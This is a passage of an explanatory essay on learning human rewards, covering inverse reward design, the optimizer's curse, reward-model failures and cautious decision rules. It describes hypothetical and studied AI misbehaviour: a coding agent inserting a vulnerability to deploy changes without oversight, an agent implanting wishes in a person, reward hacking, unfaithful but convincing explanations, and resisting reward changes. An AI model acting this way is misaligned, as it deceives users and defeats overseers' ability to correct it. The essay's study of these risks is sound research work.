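An agent can't deduce from observation alone which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about these things *normative assumptions*. People must share some of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Shah suggests that people use their own minds as a model of someone else's planner, and notes that they do this less well with people from other cultures. An agent might learn such assumptions from human writing, so nobody would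 have to list them.

The theorem doesn't show that the assumptions have to be long or strong. Assuming that people usually choose better options over worse ones is enough to rule out the man who hates apples and always takes them, but it rules out less than one might expect. Suppose Alice faces ten kinds of two-way choice and always makes each kind the same way. Her choices could be right or wrong by her own standards in 1,024 different patterns. Assuming she is right in more than half of the ten kinds leaves 386 patterns, and assuming she is right in at least nine leaves 11.

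If the remaining patterns are equally probable, each of her choices has a 66% chance of being right under the weaker assumption and a 91% chance under the stronger one. Either way, the agent does best by copying all ten. The assumption prevents a disaster, but it leaves the agent with the mimicry that Christiano describes. (If Alice varied her choices and were right more often than not in each kind, the agent could do better by always making her usual choice.)

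To correct a consistent mistake, the agent has to assume something that connects the designer's choices, such as that she has the same values or the same bias in all of them. Shah and colleagues made this assumption about bias, but Shah told the podcast AXRP that he couldn't state it formally, because a planner that follows one rule when a ball is on top of a vase and another rule everywhere else is still a single planner. In the code, "the same planner" meant one neural network, which tends to favour simple patterns. They also assumed that the planner was close to optimal, which in the code meant starting from a network that imitated optimal behaviour. Nobody had decided how rational the learner should assume people are, and Daniel Filan, the host, pointed out that the strength of this second assumption then depends on details such as how long training lasts.

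Tasks in which someone's reward is known would be a more solid basis for learning the designer model. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning and so should be twice as good as one. This would give researchers known rewards for real people, but only in tasks small enough to pay for with tickets. It also relies on the normative assumption that people value a chance of winning in proportion to its probability.

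People can also say what they value. Statements are behaviour too, so the theorem applies to them, and an agent could in principle explain everything Alice says as the opposite of what she means. It therefore has to assume that her statements are fairly reliable, and its conclusion depends on how reliable it assumes they are. Suppose she is right in at least nine of ten choices and says that she always gets the third one wrong. If the agent assumes that people name their real mistake 80% of the time and otherwise name a different choice at random, the probability that the third choice is a mistake rises from 9% to 73%, and the agent can do better than copy her. If it assumes 30%, the probability rises only to 27%, and it keeps copying her.

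This is probably the most promising of the weak assumptions, because it lets people identify mistakes that their choices don't reveal. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people are partly blind to their own biases, so their statements are likely to be least reliable about the mistakes an agent most needs to know about.

If an agent does learn the right biases, they can even help it infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the agent can't tell from her route which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the agent can infer her preference.

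Recognising that a person is irrational can also give an agent a reason to interfere with her. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can change a person's behaviour by anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. Suppose she would achieve 10 points if left alone. The agent is 99% sure that her original reward is what matters, but gives a 1% probability to a reward under which any wishes it implants count as hers. It then finds a new wish that is easy to satisfy. Implanting this wish scores 20 points under the second reward and lowers her score under the original by only 0.05 points. Interfering has an expected value of $0.01\times20+0.99\times9.95\approx10.05$, which is more than 10, so the agent interferes. A more capable agent can search through more wishes and is more likely to find one like this.

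### Whether there is an intended reward to find

The theorem assumes that a person has a reward and concerns whether anyone can recover it. Some critics doubt that she has one. Shah and colleagues note that people typically prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they sometimes take \$100 immediately rather than wait a day for \$110. If someone values money in proportion to its amount and discounts it at a constant daily rate, the first choice requires a daily discount factor above 100/110, or about 0.909, and the second requires one below it. A reward that changes with the date can fit both choices, but both are then correct under that reward, so an agent can't use it to work out which one to help her avoid.

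*The Specification Trap* makes a deeper objection, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them. If Berlin is right, there is no correct set of weights for an agent to discover, and a single number can't represent these values. Suppose Alice thinks neither of two careers is better than the other. If the careers had equal scores, adding one dollar to either salary would make that career the better choice. If they are incommensurable, the extra dollar doesn't make either one better. An agent that considers only single-number rewards may still become confident in one of them, as it can whenever its hypotheses exclude the truth.

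One technical response is to score each value separately and reject only those plans that are worse on some values and better on none. *The Specification Trap* calls this an improvement but argues that it only postpones the problem, because the agent must eventually choose among the remaining plans by weighting the values, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. The paper also rejects learning people's preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values, because those preferences can conflict in the same way.

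Defenders of value learning can reply that they never needed a complete and permanent reward. Christiano asks only for a reasonable approximation. Shah told the Future of Life Institute that he was fairly confident nobody should infer a utility function and then optimise it over the long term. His example is someone who believes in one vote per person. If people could copy themselves as software, a single voter could make millions of copies and decide every election, and present values don't settle what should happen then. He would rather have AI systems that do what people want now and adapt as people change their minds. Reward inference would be one tool for learning things like not breaking vases.

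This answers much of the objection for ordinary tasks. Lava is bad by every standard Alice has, so she doesn't need a common scale for liberty and mercy to want her robot to avoid it. The answer is weaker for an agent that plans far ahead. Shah himself points out that an agent following today's reward might make changes that people can't undo when their values change, or try to stop them from changing its reward. *The Specification Trap* adds that deferring to people on every decision doesn't scale, and an agent that can do more than its designers will have more decisions to refer to them.

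## Situations the designer never imagined

Even with a good list of candidate rewards and an accurate model of Alice's mistakes, an agent can learn only from choices she had some reason to make. For example, the robot couldn't learn whether she hates lava from her proxy for the dirt and grass routes. The inverse reward design formula gives the same result for any number of candidates, and it also applies to hazards that are much harder to notice than lava.

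### A weight that evidence can't reach

Let $v$ be the intended weight on a feature that is zero on every training route, such as metres of lava, and let $u$ be the list of all the other weights. Whatever proxy Alice writes, the robot crosses no lava in training. The lava entry in the average feature totals $\tilde\phi$ is therefore zero, and $w^\top\tilde\phi$ reduces to $u^\top\tilde\phi_u$, where $\tilde\phi_u$ contains the other totals. The same thing happens inside the normalising constant, because none of the proxies she might have written instead leads the robot over lava either. This leaves

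$$P(\tilde w\mid u,v,\tilde M)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,u^\top\tilde\phi_u)}{\int\exp(\beta\,u^\top\tilde\phi_u)\,d\tilde w}$$

which doesn't contain $v$. Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by the prior $P(u)\,P(v\mid u)$, so for any given values of the other weights,

$$P(v\mid u,\tilde w,\tilde M)=P(v\mid u)$$

The posterior for the lava weight is identical to the prior. This is the extreme case of a *prior-dominated* posterior, one that barely differs from the prior because the evidence was weak. Writing more proxies for worlds without lava wouldn't change it, and a more powerful computer would only reproduce the prior more precisely.

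The feature's weight also drops out if its total is nonzero but the same on every training route, because of the invariance to added constants that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove. Alice's proxy is therefore no evidence about anything that stayed constant in training. Every route on her maps leaves the air breathable and the neighbours alive, so the robot learns nothing from her proxy about how much she values either. This hardly matters for a robot that can only drive around a garden, but a far more capable agent might be able to change both.

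Features that barely vary are almost as hard to learn about. Suppose Alice repeatedly chooses between two proxies that are equally good except that their routes differ by $\delta$ units of some feature. At $\beta=1$, each choice adds roughly $\delta^2/4$ to the precision (one divided by the variance) of the robot's estimate of that feature's weight. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, a thousand choices reduce the standard deviation to about 0.06 when $\delta=1$, but only to 0.99 when $\delta=0.01$.

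Evidence about other weights can change the estimate of $v$ if the prior correlates those weights with $v$. Suppose the training maps contain hot sand, and the prior gives the weights on hot sand and lava a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If we learn from Alice's proxy that her weight on hot sand is −2, the expected weight on lava falls to −1. It would stay at 0 if the correlation were zero, and rise to +1 if the correlation were −0.5. Her proxy is the same in all three cases, so the estimates differ only because of the correlation someone wrote into the prior.

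The prior can then decide what the agent does. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 10 points and a new plan is worth $8+5v$. An agent whose prior for $v$ has a mean of 0 expects 8 points from the new plan and rejects it. An agent with a prior mean of 1 expects 13 and accepts it, after seeing exactly the same data. If $v$ is really −1, the second agent has given up 10 points for 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is equivalent to planning with the posterior mean, so both agents would make the same choices however wide their priors were. (The cautious planning in Lavaland did take that width into account.)

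### What greater capability changes

A robot that moves in four directions has about a million ten-step plans and about a trillion twenty-step plans. An agent that can plan further ahead and do more kinds of things gains access to plans that change things that stayed constant in training.

In her 2024 talk, Dragan imagines a system that has learned to value the happiness its users experience. In training, it can raise their happiness only in ways they approve of. With more time and new science, the best plan might be to develop "rosy-eyed glasses" that make people see the world as wonderful. This fake happiness never occurred in training, so the system never learned that it was bad. Dragan admits that the example sounds a little like science fiction, and that people might even want the glasses.

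She credits Shah with an example closer to current practice. A coding agent gets good feedback when people deploy the changes it writes, so the learned reward ends up measuring deployed changes. At first, the agent scores well by writing efficient code that passes the tests. Its developers grow to trust it and give it more permissions to run experiments. The best plan under the learned reward is now to insert a vulnerability that lets the agent deploy changes without oversight.

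Dragan also worries about features that are good only in small amounts. A little persuasion helps when someone is learning, and a little power-seeking may be necessary to finish a task. Suppose $x$ units of persuasion are worth $x-x^2/20$ points to Alice. More persuasion benefits her up to 10 units, but more than 20 is worse for her than none. If training never goes above 2 units, a simple reward of $x$ points is wrong by at most 0.2. At 50 units it predicts a gain of 50 points, but Alice actually loses 75. If the candidates include the curved reward, the agent can learn to favour it, but only slowly. At $\beta=1$, Alice would have to make about 600 choices between 2 units of persuasion and something of similar value before the odds favoured the curve by 20 to 1.

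A smarter agent is better at predicting what its plans will do. It can work out that the glasses would give people false beliefs, which a simpler agent might miss. But this prediction only tells it how much of a feature a plan would produce, and it still needs the feature's weight in the reward. Dragan thinks the danger depends mainly on whether agents can pursue goals coherently in new situations. When she gave the talk, she thought developers were already learning imperfect rewards, but that the consequences were small because agents couldn't optimise those rewards very well outside their training situations.

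### How search selects errors

Comparing more plans also makes the winning plan's score less trustworthy, even if the agent's errors average zero. Suppose several plans are equally good and the agent's score for each one contains an independent, normally distributed error. The agent picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. That error averages about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans and about 3.2 with 1,000.

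In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in decision analysis, where people rank alternatives by estimated value and the one they choose tends to disappoint them. In a 2007 correction to some of the paper's figures, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the alternatives' true values move further apart.

Overestimating a plan does harm only when it leads the agent to give up something better. Suppose Alice's agent has a familiar plan that is certainly worth 3 points. The true values of its new plans and the errors in its estimates both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

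| New plans compared | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Bayesian estimate if the agent assumes errors half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 |

An agent that takes the scores literally usually keeps the familiar plan when it compares 10 new ones. When it compares 1,000, it almost always switches to a new plan and gets about 2.3 points instead of the familiar plan's 3. When it compares a million, the plan it picks beats the familiar one by 0.4 points on average, but the gap between the chosen plan's score and its true value keeps growing.

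A Bayesian agent with the right prior has no such bias. It knows that half the variation in the scores is error, so it halves every score, and its estimates of the winners match the true values in the table. This works however many plans it compares. If $\hat V_i$ is its expected value for plan $i$ given the data $D$, and it uses only $D$ to choose the plan $i^*$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}\mid D]=\hat V_{i^*}$$

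Smith and Winkler rightly recommend Bayesian adjustment for this reason. The optimizer's curse is therefore an objection to Bayesian reward inference only if the agent's prior or its model of the errors is wrong. In the last column of the table, the agent makes a modest mistake of this kind. It assumes that the standard deviation of its errors is 0.5 instead of 1, so it reduces each score by only a fifth. With 1,000 plans, it expects 3.7 points, gives up the familiar plan and gets 2.3. Yudkowsky calls the combination of this selection effect and a flawed measure of value *Goodhart's curse*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

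Evidence can sometimes correct the prior. *The optimizer's curse (2026)*, a blog post, describes two papers that use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which considers many alternatives together to estimate how widely their true values vary. A company can improve its estimates by comparing hundreds of old forecasts with what happened. An agent has no such record for a feature that never varied in training. Its errors in valuing different plans also won't be independent, because they all come from the same wrong weight on that feature. Each error equals the mistake in the weight multiplied by the amount of the feature, so if the agent overvalues the feature, searching harder leads it to plans that contain more of that feature.

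The distribution of the errors also matters. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest estimated reward. They assume that true rewards have a maximum and that errors are independent of them. If the errors are normally distributed, huge errors are so rare that an extremely high score is more likely to come from a very good answer, so the true reward keeps improving as $N$ grows. If the errors are heavy-tailed, huge errors are common enough to give good and bad answers alike the highest scores, so as $N$ grows, the true reward of the winner eventually falls back to that of an average answer. If the errors are between these two extremes, the true reward levels off.

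Even normal errors can make search harmful if their size depends on how good an answer is. Gui and colleagues prove that if one level of true reward has the largest errors, enough search will select answers at that level. In simulations where the worst answers had the largest errors, more search eventually gave worse results than choosing at random. In one of these failing cases, the estimates still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time. Plans unlike anything in training may well follow the same pattern, because the agent's errors about them are large and drastic changes that nobody asked for are probably bad more often than good.

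### When the agent's concepts change

A much smarter agent might also stop describing the world in the terms its designers used. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them. Its old goal doesn't assign a value to anything in the new model.

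de Blanc's remedy is to translate the new states into old ones. If $T(o\mid n)$ is the probability that a new state $n$ corresponds to an old state $o$, and $U$ is the old reward, then the new state gets the reward

$$U'(n)=\sum_o T(o\mid n)\,U(o)$$

He chooses $T$ and a translation in the other direction so that the two models' predictions of sensor readings and the results of actions match as closely as possible.

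De Blanc tests this method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or between them. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors almost perfectly and split the new middle square about equally between the second and third old squares. The translated reward was therefore 1 for the right end and 0 for every other square, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

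The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see both ends in either model. The method also matches states by what they predict, but people may care about differences that the old model never needed for its predictions. If the old model had only one state for "the user is happy", the translation could give the full reward both to someone whose life is going well and to someone wearing Dragan's glasses. Armstrong calls the broader problem *model splintering*, in which features or concepts that worked in one model stop working when the agent adopts a better one.

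*The Specification Trap* gives two examples that are closer to current AI. In the first, developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. In the second, developers train an assistant to ask for consent, and users later approve things they would once have refused because the assistant has cultivated their trust. The paper argues that collecting new feedback won't solve this problem, because people express the feedback in the old vocabulary.

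The mathematics of inverse reward design supports part of this argument. If clear explanations were always faithful in training, the two features had the same total every time, and the agent could learn only the sum of their weights from the data. The prior alone determines how the agent divides that sum between them. But the paper is too pessimistic about new feedback. Once people notice that an explanation can be clear without being faithful, they can say which one they meant, and their answers to questions about the difference provide real evidence. It is harder when an agent discovers a distinction before any human does, because the agent then has to realise that people would care about it.

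Kaj Sotala argues that AI systems may form much the same concepts as people. Writing before large language models existed, he pointed to programs that represent words as points in space and learn relationships nobody explicitly taught them, such as the one between "king" and "queen". Researchers also trained image classifiers to place pictures in the same space. One classifier, trained without any pictures of cats, placed a cat picture roughly among the words for cats. Sotala concedes that these programs learned from human language, so the similarity is less surprising than it looks. Another difficulty, raised in the discussion under his post, is that if the agent's model of the world keeps changing, people will have to keep retraining whatever translates its concepts into words, without knowing for sure what the new concepts correspond to.

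### Reward models outside their training data

Developers of language models already use learned rewards on a large scale. They train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers, usually on people's choices between pairs of answers, using the Boltzmann formula with two options. Most reward models produce a single score rather than a posterior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning, defines a *generalization gap* as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on answers from a language model optimised for its scores. For example, if people slightly prefer longer answers in the training data, optimisation can make the language model's answers needlessly long.

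Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how reward models behave on unfamiliar data. They pretrained five language models of each size, differing only in random seed, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on new examples from the training distribution, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both tasks the team checked. Models with the same pretraining scored each other's top choices higher than models with different pretraining did, so they shared errors that more varied models didn't.

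Combining five reward models with different pretraining into an ensemble helped. In one summarisation test, a larger reward model scored the summaries chosen by this ensemble higher than the baseline's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. But researchers found five kinds of reward hacking that these ensembles didn't prevent. An assistant trained on the ensemble's scores gave about half its answers as lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

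An ensemble is a rough substitute for a posterior, and disagreement between its members is a measure of uncertainty. Far from the training data, however, the members may agree only because they extrapolate in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty there. A proponent of Bayesian methods can fairly reply that exact inference with a broad prior would stay uncertain in these cases. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes Bayesian reward models as generally more robust on unfamiliar data. Other researchers lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, as in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). Both approaches depend on an uncertainty estimate that doesn't fail on the same inputs as the reward model.

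The effects of pretraining can persist after a model is trained on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". A Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored "Freedom" highest. Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. When the team asked for the worst thing instead, the pattern reversed.

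The team then trained its own reward models on different amounts of data. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, and even that many didn't close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen. Two other reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preference pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve part of the original language model. The researchers tested mostly one-word answers, so the results may not carry over to longer ones. But pretraining seems to act much like a prior here, and these words describe values people often discuss. Preference data would probably do even less to correct a bias about something people have never compared.

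Gui and colleagues found that serious failures were rare on ordinary tasks. They examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, using sets of 32 answers whose correctness they could check. The top eighth of answers by reward score were worse than average in only six combinations, all involving writing code. In the largest drop they reported, the program a reward model chose from 32 was correct 17 percentage points less often than one chosen at random.

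These results count against the claim that more search always makes a learned reward fail, but they are weak evidence about far more powerful search. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top millionth of answers has almost no effect until a system compares about a million answers, so a test with 32 answers would almost certainly miss it.

### Evidence from words and history

The derivation for lava assumes that the agent's only evidence is the proxy Alice wrote. But people also talk, write and leave records, and much of this concerns situations that no robot designer ever tested. Suppose the candidate that penalizes lava and the candidate that is indifferent to it each have a probability of 50%, which no number of lava-free maps could change. Suppose also that Alice once remarked that lava would destroy the robot. If that remark is 100 times as likely from someone who wants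 the robot to avoid lava as from someone who doesn't care, it raises the probability of the first candidate to 99%.

About a decade ago, Dragan worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards, because it would have no information that anyone valued it. Google's Gemini models can now infer that people probably do. She doubts that an advanced system would fail to understand what people object to, but says that developers don't yet have a good way to extract this knowledge and include it in the reward.

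Historical records can help even with things nobody has discussed. People have often had to judge something new, such as asbestos or leaded petrol, and they recorded what they thought before and after they learned its effects. An agent could use these cases to estimate how often new things turn out worse than they first appeared. Suppose that, in the choice between the familiar plan and the new one, the agent uses these records to estimate a mean of −0.5 for $v$. The new plan is then worth 5.5 points on average, and the agent rejects it. The proxy still provides no evidence about $v$, but the prior now has a better basis than a programmer's guess.

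This is a strong reply to the idea that such priors must be arbitrary, but it works best when the new case resembles the old ones. The asbestos industry didn't search through billions of materials for the one that scored highest on a flawed measure of what people want, and people could eventually recognise and describe the harm. An agent far smarter than its designers may find plans through that kind of search, and people may never be able to recognise or describe the harm those plans cause. A prior based on past inventions could then be far too optimistic.

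## Choosing actions when the evidence does not settle the reward

An agent can't learn from Alice's proxy how she values something that never varied in training. But its posterior over that value stays wide, so the agent can at least recognise that it doesn't know. Proponents of reward inference reply that it can then be careful, either by avoiding plans it might be wrong about or by asking someone. How careful it is depends on its *decision rule*, the hand-written procedure that chooses a plan from the posterior.

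### Acting on the average candidate

The standard rule is to choose the plan with the highest expected reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this means treating the average weights as certain. Suppose a shortcut avoids 3 metres of dirt, each worth −1, by crossing one metre of unfamiliar terrain. If half the posterior gives that terrain −1,000 and the other half gives it +1,000, the average is zero, so the robot takes the shortcut, just as it would if it knew the terrain's reward was zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected this rule for Lavaland because it ignores the uncertainty that their method estimates.

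Maximising expected reward can guard against small chances of disaster. A 1% chance of −1,000 lowers a plan's expected value by 10 points, which would easily rule out the shortcut. The rule fails when an equal chance of an equally large gain cancels the possible loss, and a prior centred on zero makes them cancel for every unfamiliar feature.

### Planning for the worst case

The inferring robot in Lavaland drew a set of weights $\{w_i\}$ from its posterior and chose the route whose lowest score among them was highest:

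$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\;\min_i\; w_i^\top\phi(\xi)$$

This version judges the whole route by a single candidate. In a stricter version, each step $s_t$ of the route can have a different worst candidate:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\;\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\;\min_i\; w_i^\top\phi(s_t)$$

Suppose a short route crosses one metre of ash and one metre of moss, and a long route crosses 7 metres of dirt at −1 each, for a total of −7. One candidate reward function gives ash −5 and moss 0, and the other gives ash 0 and moss −5. If the agent takes the worst case over each whole route, the short route scores −5 and beats the long one. If the agent takes the worst case at each step, the short route scores −10 and loses, although neither candidate penalises both ash and moss.

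The stricter version was much more robust when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two, although it looks excessive. They suspect this is because the robot works from a limited sample of candidate rewards. Suppose a map has five unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled candidate has an even chance of penalising each of them. With ten samples, there is a 99.5% chance that every terrain is penalised by at least one sample, but only a 27% chance that at least one sample penalises all five.

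Planning for the worst sampled reward also makes a robot with a faster computer more cautious, because it can draw more samples, even if it has learned nothing new. If the prior for an unfamiliar weight is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 10 samples averages −1.5 and the lowest of a million averages −4.9. One remedy is to average a fixed share of the samples, such as the lowest 5%, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. That average is about −2.1 however many samples the robot draws. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances this measure against expected reward, lets the user set how much risk to accept, and reports better overall performance than either expected-reward or pure worst-case planning.

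Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a similar dial for language models trained on human feedback. They replace an uncertain reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r=-\tau\,\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

which approaches the average when $\tau$ is large and the worst case when $\tau$ is small. Take a plan worth 10 points under 99% of the posterior and −100 under the other 1%. Its average is 8.9. At $\tau=50$ it scores 6.1, and at $\tau=20$ it scores −14.7, so an agent that could do nothing for 0 points would accept it at one setting and reject it at the other. Nothing in the evidence about Alice determines which setting is right. In the training that Hahami and colleagues study, $\tau$ is also the number that controls how far the model may drift from its starting point, so developers may well have chosen it for a different reason.

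### Measuring caution from a reference point

Cautious rules have another difficulty that expected reward avoids. Suppose one candidate reward function values plan A at 5 and plan B at 3, while another values A at 2 and B at 3. The table lists each plan's value under the first candidate, then the second.

| Where each candidate puts its zero | Plan A | Plan B | Worst case of A | Worst case of B | Choice |
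|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 2 | 3 | B |
| At plan B | +2, −1 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | B |
| At plan A | 0, 0 | −2, +1 | 0 | −2 | A |

The rows differ only in where zero reward is set, so the candidates' preferences are the same in each. The evidence can't determine where zero belongs, because adding a constant to the features in training leaves the posterior unchanged. If the candidates are equally probable, A's expected reward is half a point higher than B's in all three rows. Under the worst-case rule, the reference plan always scores zero, so another plan can beat it only if it is better under every candidate.

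Someone therefore has to choose the reference by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- The starting position, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when its candidates disagree strongly.
- The average features of the behaviour that the proxy produced in training, which makes the robot try to reproduce that behaviour.
- A measure of how much reward all the available routes offer under each candidate, which makes the robot choose routes that compare well with the alternatives.

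The training average worked best. The team attributes this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a route like those it already knew. It expects the right choice to vary with the situation.

Choosing the reference for a more powerful agent amounts to deciding in advance what counts as safe. Standing still is a good default for a robot on a lawn, but a poor one for an agent that already runs a power grid. Another possible default is to do what a human demonstrator would do. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains how an agent that measures its losses against a demonstrator can still outperform her. The agent imitates her where its candidate reward functions disagree and departs from her where they agree that something is good or bad. This compromise is sensible, but it permits improvements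 only where the posterior already has little uncertainty about the reward.

### Lava and the pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a risk-averse robot avoids good things, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. Neither lava nor gold appeared in training, so if the prior allows that either could be terrible, the worst-case rule keeps the robot away from both.

Worst-case planning does little harm when the robot's job is to cross a lawn. But an agent far smarter than its designers is useful mostly for new plans, which are likely to change things that stayed constant in training. A worst-case planner could still find faster or cheaper ways to do familiar things, since these would score well under every candidate reward function. But it would reject a new kind of medicine as well as a new kind of poison, because at least one candidate would give each a low score.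 *Pessimism* in language models has a similar drawback. *From Curiosity to Caution* penalizes unfamiliar answers, which lowers the score of a brilliant and unusual answer as well as one that exploits the reward model.

### Cautious Bayesian agents

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent that limits its caution to plausible dangers. They note an earlier finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in tests. Their agent ranks its hypotheses about the world by posterior probability, keeps enough of the most probable ones to cover a chosen share of the total probability, such as 95%, and plans for the worst case among them. When a human mentor seems likely to do better, the agent sometimes lets her choose the next action.

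Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove that designers can make it cautious enough that, with high probability, it won't be the first to cause any given event of limited complexity, even if nobody has described the event in advance. However, the proof assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses, and the agent ignores any hypothesis outside the share of its posterior that it covers. In the garden example, ten proxies lowered the probability that Alice minds noise to 0.0007%. An agent that covers 99.999% of its posterior would ignore that possibility and drive under the window.

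Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the idea to a *guardrail*, a separate check that can veto an agent's actions. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority could outvote her, so the committee acts only when every member, including her, considers the risk acceptable. To exclude implausible theories, the guardrail uses a theory only if its posterior probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior probability of that theory and all more probable ones. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail never excludes the true theory.

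Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game where an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. With 1,024 equally probable theories, a 95% guarantee required $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to one, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories' predictions. They list overcaution as an open problem.

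Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, produce caution by changing what the agent thinks it could lose. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$. If a new situation has a probability $p$ of bringing $-L$ forever, the agent's expected value is at most $1-(L+1)p$, and it yields to a mentor when that value falls to −1. With $L=1{,}000$, a 0.2% chance is enough. The agent will never be the first to cause an event $E$ if

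$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and $C$ is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the $L$ required, so a catastrophe that takes 100 bits to describe needs an $L$ about $10^{30}$ times as large as the constant alone would require. The harms that are hardest to describe therefore require the most extreme caution.

The theorem applies to good events too. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, and that it may never perform better than its mentors can. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that those mentors are safe.

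Related work on asking for help also uses the mentor as its standard. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent maximises the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Small risks add up under this measure, so a 99.9% chance of safety at each step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps. The aim is for the agent to become nearly as safe as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward, assuming that what they learn in one situation carries over to similar ones. These results are most reassuring when the mentor already knows how to act safely, and much less so when the agent's plans are beyond her understanding.

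### What a question is worth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to dealing with misspecified objectives. An answer could tell the robot whether it has found lava or gold. The *value of information* measures how much that would help. If $V_x$ is the value of plan $x$ and $a$ is the answer,

$$\text{value of information}=\mathbb{E}_a\Big[\max_x \mathbb{E}[V_x\mid a]\Big]-\max_x\mathbb{E}[V_x]$$

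Suppose a new plan is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and a familiar plan is worth 0. If the agent doesn't ask which value is right, it can expect 0 from either plan. If it asks and gets a correct answer, it gains 100 half the time and uses the familiar plan otherwise, so asking is worth 50 on average. If it instead thinks the chance of +100 is one in a thousand, asking is worth 0.1.

Mindermann and colleagues choose questions by a related measure, the expected information about the intended reward. They take the agent's uncertainty about Alice's answer and subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew her reward. Without the subtraction, the agent would favour questions that she answers almost at random. They note that she may struggle to compare two rewards that lead to very different bad behaviours, so in another version she adjusts the weights of a few features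 while watching the effect on particular routes.

Shah's case for spending a thousand years out of a billion on one bit about the reward is a value-of-information calculation. If the bit has a probability $p$ of doubling the value the agent achieves, waiting is worthwhile when

$$(1-10^{-6})(1+p)>1$$

which gives his threshold of about one in a million. A far more capable agent, with more to gain or lose, should on this reasoning be extremely patient.

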